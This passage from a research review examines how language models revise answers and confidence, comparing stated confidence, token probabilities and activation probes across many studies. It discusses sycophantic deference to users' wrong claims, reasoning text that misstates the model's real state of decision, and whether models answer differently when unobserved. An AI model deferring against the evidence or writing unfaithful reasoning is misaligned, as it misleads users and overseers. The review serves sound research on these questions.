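Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence for what neuroscientists call second-order confidence, in which a partly separate process evaluates a decision after the brain has made it. They argue that a first-order system, which uses one signal both to choose an answer and to rate it, can never detect its own errors because the chosen answer always has the highest score. That claim is too strong for open-ended questions, where the most likely answer can have a probability of only 0.3. A first-order system could then correctly report that its answer is probably wrong, although it couldn't name a better one. But a first-order account doesn't easily explain why stated confidence predicts verdicts on wrong answers while log-probability doesn't.

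### From the verdict to the second answer

Each model's verdict on its answer largely determined whether it changed that answer. Gemma rejected 540 of its wrong answers and changed about 98% of them. It approved the other 1,224 and changed 27% of them. Qwen changed 85% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 17% of those it had approved. It changed only 0.7% of the right answers it had approved.

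Part of this effect may come from the prompt, which told the model "You said: N" just before asking for the correct answer. Repeating the rejected answer would have contradicted that verdict. Replacing some of the displayed verdicts with their opposites would show how much of the effect comes from the displayed letter and how much from the model's evaluation.

When the models changed a wrong answer, stated confidence predicted little better than chance whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.524 in Gemma and 0.528 in Qwen. Answer log-probability did no better in Gemma (0.518). The strength of the verdict, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N, was also close to chance in both models. Gemma corrected about a third of the wrong answers it changed, whatever its verdict had been. Qwen did slightly better after approving the original answer (35%)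 than after rejecting it (26%).

The likely reason is that all of these measures describe the original answer. Suppose a model gives its original answer a probability of 0.35 on two questions. On the first question, a single alternative has 0.33, while on the second, the remaining 0.65 is spread evenly over 65 alternatives. If the original answer is wrong, the best alternative is right about half the time on the first question and 1.5% of the time on the second, even though confidence in the original answer is the same on both.

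A yes-or-no question should be different, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other. Zhang (2026) partly tests this in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Zhang used information from the first answer to decide whether to request a revision, and compared this with always keeping the first answer and with always revising. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a simple threshold on token-based confidence beat both policies in 10 of 17 runs. It did so in 4 of 14 runs on school maths, but in only 1 of 15 on Corr2Cause, a set of yes-or-no questions about causal inference, so having only two options does not guarantee that the threshold will help. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every run that the test questions were separate from the training questions.

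The gains in accuracy are also weaker evidence of self-assessment than they seem. Kumaran and colleagues prohibited reasoning in the first prompt but allowed it in the final one, and the second answers often included reasoning. This might have raised accuracy even if the model never checked its first answer. Asking the original question afresh, with reasoning allowed, would test this.

### What the probes add

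The probe predicted the verdict almost perfectly from the model's activations before it read the request to verify. A second probe, trained to predict changes of answer, also captured information missing from the verdict. Among the wrong answers that Gemma had approved, this probe predicted which ones the model would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the reported measures combined.

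The probe was bound to predict the verdicts somewhat better than the stated confidence did, because the researchers trained it on verdicts, using thousands of activations from the same prompt that produced them. The stated confidence was one of ten classes and came from an earlier prompt. The comparison shows that the activations contain more information about the coming verdict than the stated confidence does. It doesn't show that the model had a more accurate opinion and reported only part of it, because the verdict was often wrong.

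In a causal test, Kumaran and colleagues erased the answer's content and restored only the activations at the line break. This recovered about 74% of Gemma's lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and about 70% of Qwen's. They did not test whether these activations affect the second answer.

Another probe predicted which changes would succeed, although the reported measures had not. Its AUROC was 0.614 for Gemma (856 changed answers) and 0.679 for Qwen (741). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to correct the error.

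A simpler explanation is that the probe detects how familiar the question is. To rule this out, the researchers estimated the model's knowledge of each question from twenty sampled answers and found that the probe still improved the prediction. But that test probably covered many more answers than the 856 changed ones, because the probe's contribution was about ten times as large by the same statistic (99 against 9.5). Most of that contribution could have come from predicting which right answers would stay right.

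The signal for successful corrections also didn't transfer between tasks. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a probe trained on that task predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.862. The probe trained on trivia scored only 0.547 on MNLI, and the MNLI probe scored 0.477 on trivia. If there is an internal sign that an error is correctable, it takes a different form in each task.

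### Predicting a change without knowing the truth

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 3 4B to predict whether it would change its answer to a maths question on the next turn. They used equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so guessing would be right half the time. When the user kept writing "Think again", the probe's accuracy was 0.88 to 0.89 from the third of the model's layers onward. When the user wrote "You are wrong", it was between 0.51 and 0.58. (The plot calls these values predicted probabilities, but the method describes them as accuracy.)

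The early rise is a reason for caution because the model has probably done little to evaluate a maths problem by the third layer. The probe may have used something simpler, such as the length of the conversation or whether the answer had already changed once. Comparing changed and unchanged answers from the same turn, with the same history of changes, would test this.

Even perfectly predicting whether a model will change an answer wouldn't establish whether the answer is right. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model will change 20 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. A perfect probe would flag the 40 answers that will change, and half of those are right, compared with only a third of the other 60. Someone who treated the flag as a sign of error would therefore distrust the group that is more often right.

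He and colleagues also modelled how accuracy changes over repeated requests. If $p_{TF}$ is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong on the next turn and $p_{FT}$ is the chance that a wrong one becomes right, accuracy settles at

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty=\frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF}+p_{FT}}$$

In this formula, if a model switches with probability $s$ and picks at random among the other $k-1$ options, then $p_{TF}=s$ and $p_{FT}=s/(k-1)$, so accuracy settles at $1/k$ whatever its starting point. MathQA, the set of maths questions, has five options per question, so random switching would give 20%. Under repeated "You are wrong" messages, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy started at 31.5% and was estimated to settle at 21.8%. This is close to the random-switching figure, though a mixture of good and bad revisions could also produce it.

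When a model starts below chance, random answer changes can also raise its accuracy and look like self-correction. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose from about 10% to 12% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and He and colleagues suggest that random switching caused the increase.

The same explanation may apply to some of the gains reported in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% on multiple-choice questions from the same exam, but it kept only 37% of its initially correct answers. A model that recognised its errors should have kept more of its correct answers.

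Their results on Boolean satisfiability problems were quite different. The task, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, is hard, but checking a proposed solution is easy. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. Here the model can find a real reason to change its answer by checking it, even though the user has supplied no new information. Confidence in the new answer should then rise, but neither Stav and colleagues nor He and colleagues measured it.

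### Confidence measured again after the revision

Kumaran and colleagues measured stated confidence once, before verification. The strength of the verdict is a second measure of confidence in the original answer, much like P(True), and it correlated with stated confidence at 0.60 in Gemma and 0.54 in Qwen. The correlation is across different questions, so it doesn't show that either measure changed. The researchers didn't ask the models how sure they were of the second answer, so the experiment can't show whether a successful correction made them more confident than a failed one.

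Pawitan and Holmes asked for a confidence score after both the first and second answers to the causal questions. The share of GPT-4o's scores at 95 or above rose from 40% to 66%, although its accuracy stayed at 67% and it kept 98% of its answers. Reconsidering its answers seems to have raised its stated confidence. But the earlier score was almost certainly still in the conversation, and asking for a score a second time may have been enough to raise it.

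GPT-4 Turbo's confidence scores became more informative after it was asked to rethink its answers. Before the request, answers with high and low scores were about equally accurate (72% and 71%). Afterward, answers with high scores were 68% accurate and those with low scores were 45% accurate, though only about 30 answers had low scores. Tran found a similar improvement in Qwen2.5-7B after an objection. Pawitan and Holmes did not report token probabilities for the second answers, so neither result can be compared with a change in internal confidence.

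*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models critique their own answers and confidence over five rounds, with all earlier rounds visible. On average, Llama's stated confidence fell and Qwen's rose on all three sets of questions. Since no round supplied new information, these trends seem to depend more on the model than on the questions. Calibration got worse on factual questions and improved slightly on maths. When Qwen2.5-7B critiqued its answers to questions comparing facts, its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.195 to 0.238, but its AUROC stayed at 0.63, meaning the new ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

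In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured token-based confidence in a similar process, where Llama 2 7B gave itself feedback and then revised its answers. With basic prompting, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose and accuracy fell over the rounds. They describe this as growing overconfidence, though either the fall in accuracy or the repetition of answers could have raised the ECE by itself.

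These two trends could come from differences between the experiments, so together they don't establish that Llama's stated confidence falls while its token probability rises. Zong and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model on different questions and reported average confidence, whereas Huang and colleagues reported calibration error.

Zhang measured Qwen2.5-7B's token-based confidence in the correct answers to BoolQ questions before and after the model revised its answers. That confidence fell on a substantial share of the questions, so reconsideration can lower a model's confidence in the correct answer without any outside pressure. Zhang did not ask the model to state its confidence, so the study does not show whether it would have reported lower or higher confidence on those questions.

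## Stated forecasts, reasoning text and internal probes in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often a long one, before they answer. Like stated confidence and internal measures, this text records a revision, and it should also show why the model changed its estimate. In the main experiment on forecasting, the stated probability and a probe usually moved in the same direction when the evidence changed, but the reasoning often showed no sign of the change. The probe's reading may have come partly from the same text that led up to the stated number, however.

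### Removing or adding a news article

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events. A typical prompt contains several news articles and a question, such as where a court hearing will take place. The model reasons, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right.

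In the removal test, the researchers deleted one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the full prompt. The model answered every version three times, and they averaged its stated probabilities. They ran the full prompts through the same process as a control.

Reasoning text varies from one sample to the next even when the prompt stays the same, so they measured its change against that variation:

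$$\text{change in reasoning}=\mathrm{sim}(\text{control},\text{control})-\mathrm{sim}(\text{control},\text{removed})$$

Here sim is the average of two similarity scores, one for shared words and one for matching character sequences. A result of zero or less means that removing the article changed the text no more than sampling again did.

In the insertion test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and mentioned it on 81.2% of questions. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on 12 questions (2.5%).

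The internal measure was a probe that weights activations from layer 20 across the whole text and predicts whether the answer will be right.

| Change in stated probability compared with | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the reasoning text | 1,303 removals | Rank correlation 0.215 |
| Change in the probe's estimate | 1,792 removals and insertions | Rank correlation 0.565, same direction in 83.6% |
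| Change in the probe's estimate, where the reasoning text did not change | 107 removals | Same direction in 78.5% |

The last row comes from the 460 removals that moved the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of them, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

The two correlations are not quite comparable, because one covers only removals and the other also includes insertions. The model adopted most of the inserted false articles, which probably caused large shifts in both the stated probability and the probe. Adding large shifts to small ones raises a correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. The removals alone avoid this problem, and in 84 of the 107 the probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

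### How much of the shift came from the missing article

Sarfati and colleagues corrected the change in reasoning for sampling variation, but they give no such correction for the stated probability. If forecasts from an unchanged prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of three forecasts has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13}\approx 0.82\,\sigma$$

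With $\sigma=0.066$, about 35% of these differences would exceed 0.05 by chance, the same share of removals that Sarfati and colleagues count as large (460 of 1,303). A spread of 0.066 is plausible for a model that often gives different answers to the same question. All removals for a question are also compared with the same control, so an unusually high control average would make every article appear to have supported the forecast.

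In some of the 107 cases, the removal may therefore have had no effect, so there was no effect for the reasoning text to mention. This would not undermine the agreement between the stated probability and the probe. If the model happens to think of a strong argument in one sample but not in another, both measures may shift, and they would still agree about that reply.

The test also misses some changes in the reasoning. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses a conclusion but hardly changes the word overlap, so a text counted as unchanged may weigh the evidence quite differently.

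The analysis also does not separate replies that changed the answer from replies that kept it. Both measures describe the current answer, so they can miss a loss of confidence in the original one.

### What the probe may be reading

The probe was trained to predict correctness, not the stated probability. But its inputs are activations from text the model has generated, which may include a draft of the forecast, such as "I would put this at about 70%". A probe that detected such phrases would predict correctness fairly well, because the stated probability does. Its output would also change with the stated probability whenever the evidence changed.

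Sarfati and colleagues controlled for such leaks in other experiments, but not in the one where they removed and inserted articles. They trained correctness probes on two GLM models, then dropped replies that revealed the answer or a probability partway through the reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of 2,960 test replies were usable. On those, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of stated confidence, with an interval that just included zero (−0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 replies remained and the probe's advantage was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149). In a test on maths problems, they cut off the text before the first final answer.

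Deleting explicit numbers would not fully solve the problem, because the rest of the reasoning also reveals confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, had a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reason for about 3,400 tokens on 270 questions and then state its confidence. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read only the reasoning, listed the candidate answers and assigned each a probability $p_i$ of being the one DeepSeek would give. The entropy of those probabilities served as its measure of uncertainty:

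$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 1 for an even split between two answers and 0.47 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The reader's score separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851).

The prompt made GPT-4o-mini's task easier by telling DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and the published example contains the remark "My confidence is high". GPT-4o-mini may also have known some of the answers. Its scores were about as accurate as DeepSeek's, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.57, so it did not simply recover DeepSeek's number. Still, if another model can extract this much from the text, a probe on the activations of that text probably can too.

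*Why2Speak* (2026) compares activation probes with a simple classifier given only the words of the prompt. The probes were only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterward. This comparison is a partial model for a control in the forecasting experiment, where the classifier would also need to be given the reasoning, since a leak would occur in that text.

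Reading the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would be a cleaner test. Eternis-Forecaster's probes reach an AUROC of about 0.76 at that point. If removing an article moved that reading in the same direction as the later stated probability, the change could not have come from a forecast in the reasoning text.

 

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information than the model can put into words. For Eternis-Forecaster, a late-reading probe and the stated probability separated right answers from wrong ones equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated (ECE 0.044 against 0.093). When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. Rescaling the stated probabilities might have corrected much of this miscalibration without access to the activations. The results for the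 GLM models support the conclusion better, because their probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

### Token probability after a news item

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, ran a similar comparison using token probability instead of a probe. They paired yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with 1,613 news items and checked whether six small models revised their forecasts as the site's users did. The models were three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and their base counterparts.

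Both measures changed too little. The stated forecast matched the direction of the human revision (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, and token probability matched it in 21% to 34%. These rates seem inconsistent with the claim in the paper's summary that models often get the direction right. They were low partly because models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, and a repeated rating counted as a miss if the human forecast had moved at all. When Yuan and colleagues asked only which way the news should move the forecast, agreement for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 34% to 49%.

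Similar scores don't show that stated confidence and token probability moved together, since each could have moved in the same direction as humans on different questions. The token measure was the mean probability of the tokens the model generated, which can reflect fluent wording as much as the probability the model assigns to the event.

### Forecasts without any reasoning

A reasoning model can revise an answer before anyone sees it. Sarfati and colleagues tested how much reasoning changes the answers of the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They gave the model an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer immediately, and compared those answers with its normal ones.

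The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Across the 302 standard test questions, the rank correlation between average confidence in the two conditions was 0.90, and neither average was systematically higher. On two sets of questions from a different news source, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78.

The answers changed more than the confidence did. On the standard questions, the forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer only 67% of the time. Some mismatches must come from sampling, but the model probably changed its answer to many questions while reporting much the same confidence. The ratings may therefore reflect how hard a question is rather than how good either answer is. The paper gives a similar explanation for why stated confidence poorly predicted which questions would benefit from reasoning.

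Reasoning raised the token probability of the leading answer on about two thirds of questions, while accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points. Of the questions the model got wrong without reasoning, it corrected 4% with reasoning and settled on the same wrong answer in 72%. Stated confidence, which stayed steady, therefore matched the small gain in accuracy better than token probability did. Some of the rise in token probability may come from repetition, since the model usually names the answer in its reasoning before giving it.

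Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better when the model reasoned first. Without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance. After 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it was 0.80. Confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

Some of that improvement came from maths problems, which the model could hardly solve without working through them. But on factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Reasoning can therefore make stated confidence more informative even when it barely improves accuracy.

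The two models differ in training, and the forecasting prompts often supply the relevant evidence, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model they tested has no usable internal estimate of its uncertainty until it has written out the alternatives, but their experiment shows only that its stated number did not reflect such an estimate. Eternis-Forecaster's activations predicted correctness before any reasoning, and Miao and Ungar found that other models contained information about accuracy that their ratings largely did not reflect.

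How early an answer becomes fixed also depends on the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models could give the right answer after their first reasoning step on fewer than 5% of the school maths problems they eventually solved.

### Answers that probes find before the text reveals them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, as they reasoned through multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe to predict which option the model will finally choose, whether or not it is right. They used beginnings of different lengths from each response as training data, so the probe can give a probability for every option at any point in the response.

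The researchers compared the probe with two other methods. In one, called forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and read the model's probabilities for the four options. In the other, they showed the partial text to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to judge whether the model had revealed a choice.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and forced answering could usually identify the final answer from the start, well before Gemini could. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given its eventual answer a probability above 90% from the first step. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

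Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model already has a confident answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. Part of the gap comes from instructing Gemini to give no answer rather than guess too early. But forced answering, which needs no trained probe, showed the same difference between easy and hard questions.

A probe may find an answer early that the model has not settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether such probes detect the final answer or just the option the model is about to mention. On a synthetic reasoning task, they read Qwen3.5-4B's activations immediately before it named a wrong option. One probe identified that option 96.6% of the time, while another identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, barely above chance.

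The order reversed on MMLU with Qwen3-8B and a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned, even before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer 11.5% of the time. This supports the claim that the probe detects the model's answer early on such questions. It doesn't show when the model commits to that answer, because later reasoning could still overturn it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between detecting an answer and the model committing to it.

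### Probe shifts and written reversals

Reasoning text often contains phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If these are only habits of style, they should appear just as often when the model's internal confidence is high. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every point where the model corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then separated out the responses in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

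| Reversals per reasoning step on MMLU-Redux | Probe confident throughout | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Reversals were about twice as common when the probe was not confident throughout. This difference is some evidence that reversals reflect real uncertainty, but it is far too small to support the claim in the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe.

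The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many reversals occurred in the confident responses. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step. If $x$ is the share of all steps that came from confident responses, then

$$0.020\,x+0.045\,(1-x)=0.038$$

so $x$ is 0.28, and those steps contained about 15% of the reversals. The same calculation gives about 10% for GPT-OSS. The "other" responses also include many without a large shift, such as one in which the probe rises steadily from 85% to 99%.

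A difficult question could cause both the low probe confidence and the reversals, so their timing within a response is more informative. Boppana and colleagues looked for reversals within ten steps of a change of at least 20 points in the probability of the leading option. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied considerably with the window length and shift size. They conclude that the shifts and reversals are not consistently linked in timing.

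Individual cases can still be convincing. Asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model began considering the differences between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer at about the same time. Nobody asked the model for its confidence during any of these responses, so the experiment compares the probe with written signs of doubt rather than a stated number.

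### Explanations of opposite answers

If a model's reasoning explains why it changed its mind, that reasoning should differ when the same model reaches the opposite conclusion. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this on eight models with factual questions and documents that contradicted the right answer. One prompt gave the model its earlier answer and then a source that disagreed with it. Another gave it the document with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge.

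In 71 cases involving questions about obscure subjects, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Each case compares two separate conversations, so it is not a revision in the usual sense. The reasoning in the two conversations was almost as similar (0.784, where identical texts score 1) as in pairs where the answer stayed the same (0.817). Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

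In one pair of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed a document's claim that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Both responses mentioned his comet discoveries and his work with the guitar. One accepted the claim and the other rejected it, each with a stated confidence of 4 out of 5.

The similarity scores probably understate how much the explanations changed. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", the phrases most likely to explain why a model trusted one source over the other. The remaining text was mostly facts about the subject, which should stay the same whichever answer the model gives. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was reliably less similar when its answer flipped. The difference was 0.132, and that result comes from 12 pairs.

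On the obscure questions, models that gave lower ratings of their confidence were somewhat more likely to follow the document. Ratings were also slightly higher when the models had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The models gave each rating after their reasoning and before their final answer, so it's unclear which answer the rating described. The study included no internal measurements, so it can't show whether the ratings followed a change in token probability or in the activations.

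In models that keep a separate internal chain of thought, that text was less similar across the flip pairs (0.709) than the explanation shown to the user (0.787). Most of the difference came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The visible explanation may therefore understate doubts that appear in the longer reasoning, although the chain of thought could also vary more for reasons unrelated to the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) describes a related mismatch under user pressure, in which a model's reasoning stays correct but its final answer changes to a wrong one.

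## Whether a changed answer is a changed estimate or deference to the user

A model that gives up an answer after an objection may have updated its estimate of which answer is right, perhaps by too much. It may instead be deferring to the user, saying what the user wants to hear while its estimate stays the same. In that case, any drop in its stated confidence is only politeness.

Token probability can't separate these explanations on its own. Whatever makes a model write A instead of B, it will usually give "A" a high probability just before writing it. Other tests can help, because the two explanations predict different results:

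| Test | Deference predicts | Updating predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the claim to someone other than the user | The claim has less effect | The effect depends on how reliable the source seems |
| Tell the model that the user won't see the answer | The model keeps its original answer | No difference |
| Ask separately whether the new answer is true | A low rating | A higher rating than before the objection |
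| Supply evidence for the original answer | The model returns to it at once | The model returns only if the evidence is strong enough |

In earlier results, Gemma's exaggerated response to an adviser of known accuracy looks like updating that went too far, while the sharp drop in P(True) when Qwen2.5-7B accepted a user's wrong answer looks like deference. A model could also partly update its estimate and partly defer to the user.

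### The same claim from different sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models often agree with a user's false belief because they treat it as evidence and give it too much weight. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro questions that each model had answered correctly. They added to each question a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. They varied whether the endorsement came from the user, someone the user had asked, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

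The models adopted wrong options from every source tested, but they followed the credible sources far more often than the user. When the user and another source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer more often chose the option from the source that seemed more trustworthy. A user who only reported a tool's result influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself. The pattern was similar when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

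The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, as they should. On a question with ten options, suppose a source of accuracy $a$ spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong ones. Its endorsement should then multiply the odds of the endorsed option, relative to any other option, by

$$\frac{a}{(1-a)/9}$$

For the three source accuracies in the experiment, 20%, 50% and 90%, this factor is 2.25, 9 and 81. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the endorsed option 0.05, the odds are 18 to 1 in favour of its own answer, so it should switch only for the most accurate source. The true factors would be smaller here, because real sources make plausible mistakes more often than implausible ones.

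In one result, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own belief than when the user attributed it to someone else. Whose claim it is therefore seems to matter somewhat, which favours deference, although a user who passes on another person's answer without endorsing it may also be signalling doubt.

To include changes that would help, Shapira and colleagues added an equal number of questions that the models had answered wrongly, each with a claim endorsing the right option. Across both sets of questions, Opus 5 adopted the endorsed option 21% of the time when the claim came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a trustworthy source. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but even if all the changes behind its 27% were corrections, it rejected nearly half of the correct claims from trustworthy sources.

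Prompts that warned models against agreeing with users made them less willing to follow the user, but also less willing to follow other sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the four commercial models). A lower rate of agreement with users is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at judging claims.

### When the user cannot see the answer

If a model agrees in order to please the user, it should agree less when the user will never read its answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that only factual correctness affected the score.

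The user's false belief pulled answers toward the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions. The models could identify who would receive the reply, and they used this information in a separate points game where the best choice depended on it, so they had not simply ignored the instructions.

This is good evidence against strategic deference, in which the model privately favours one answer but gives another for the reader's sake. It's weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing, because if training rewarded a model for agreeing with people, the habit could persist even when a prompt says that nobody is watching. Telling the models that only correctness counted may also have removed a reason to please the user in both conditions, so it would help to add a third condition in which the user's approval affected the score.

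In debates between models, stated confidence also changed little when the opponent could see it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions over three rounds and bet between 0 and 100 on winning after each speech. The opponent could see these bets in only one of the four set-ups. When models debated copies of themselves, the average opening bet was 64.1 in private and 63.5 in public, and the average closing bet was 75.2 in private and 74.2 in public. This is only indirect evidence about deference to users, because the bets were shown to an opponent rather than a user.

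Prasad and Nguyen suggest that models adjusted their public bets strategically, because these bets disagreed with the models' written reasoning more often than private bets did. But this difference appeared only where the reasoning contained a number. In those cases, 20.4% of public bets and 17.6% of private bets disagreed with the reasoning. Across all cases, the rate was about 14% for both. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the bets and reasoning disagreed, and it had to interpret vague phrases whenever the reasoning contained no number.

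The bets are also an imperfect measure of confidence. The winner collected both bets, so the most profitable bet did not generally match the model's chance of winning. One model planned to bet the maximum because it expected its copy to do the same.

Still, the bets rose while the opponent was arguing against the model, even though stated confidence often falls when a user objects to an assistant's answer. The debaters had a side to defend and had just written more arguments for it, so a model's role may affect its stated confidence as much as the strength of the objection does.

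### Removing the weights that support agreement

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether agreement with users and updating on other sources depend on the same parts of a network. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and collected 512 replies from each in which it had given in to a user. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set it to zero:

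$$\Delta \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the reply, which is higher when the model assigns the reply a lower probability. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

When a user pushed back on a correct answer, Llama changed it 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%, and Qwen 14.8%, down from 38.1%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models' scores on general tests changed little.

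The researchers had selected the weights without using any claims from experts, textbooks or tools, yet the models also became less responsive to those. The table shows how far a claim raised the log odds of the answer it endorsed:

| Claim | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
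| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

These values come from raw token probabilities, so their absolute size is a poor measure of how strong the models took the evidence to be. Comparisons within a model are safer. Before the weights were removed, a user's unsupported belief in a wrong answer moved Llama 86% as far as a claim from a reliable source did, and Qwen 66% as far. Removing the weights also cut Llama's movement toward right answers by about half.

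The researchers also selected weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of these weights, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were among the original 1,000. When the researchers repeated the original selection with new examples, the overlap was 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. Selecting weights based on plain factual recall gave an overlap of about 1%.

The overlap shows that the two behaviours use some of the same weights, but those weights could be doing something simpler than estimating what is true. Both kinds of prompt name an option, and some of the shared weights may just help the model copy that option into its answer. The recall questions can't rule this out because they contain no claim to copy.

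Challenges that cast doubt on an answer without suggesting another are more informative. In Llama, removing the weights reduced the response to challenges that named another answer by 35% to 53%, but reduced the response to challenges that only cast doubt by just 11% to 17%. Copying could therefore explain much of the effect in Llama. In Qwen, the two reductions were similar, at 25% to 42% when the challenge named an answer and 34% to 41% when it only cast doubt, which fits a more general mechanism.

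All this evidence concerns which claims and weights change a model's answer. Shapira and colleagues did not ask the models how sure they were, so they could not compare a change in stated confidence with an internal one.

### A user's opinion and a third party's

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that it was acceptable in a given culture. In one version of the prompt nobody gave an opinion, in a second a named third party predicted the outcome, and in a third the user predicted it. Comparing the last two versions isolates the effect of the opinion coming from the user.

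The table shows the average changes in the log odds of the stated probability:

| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Extra change when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
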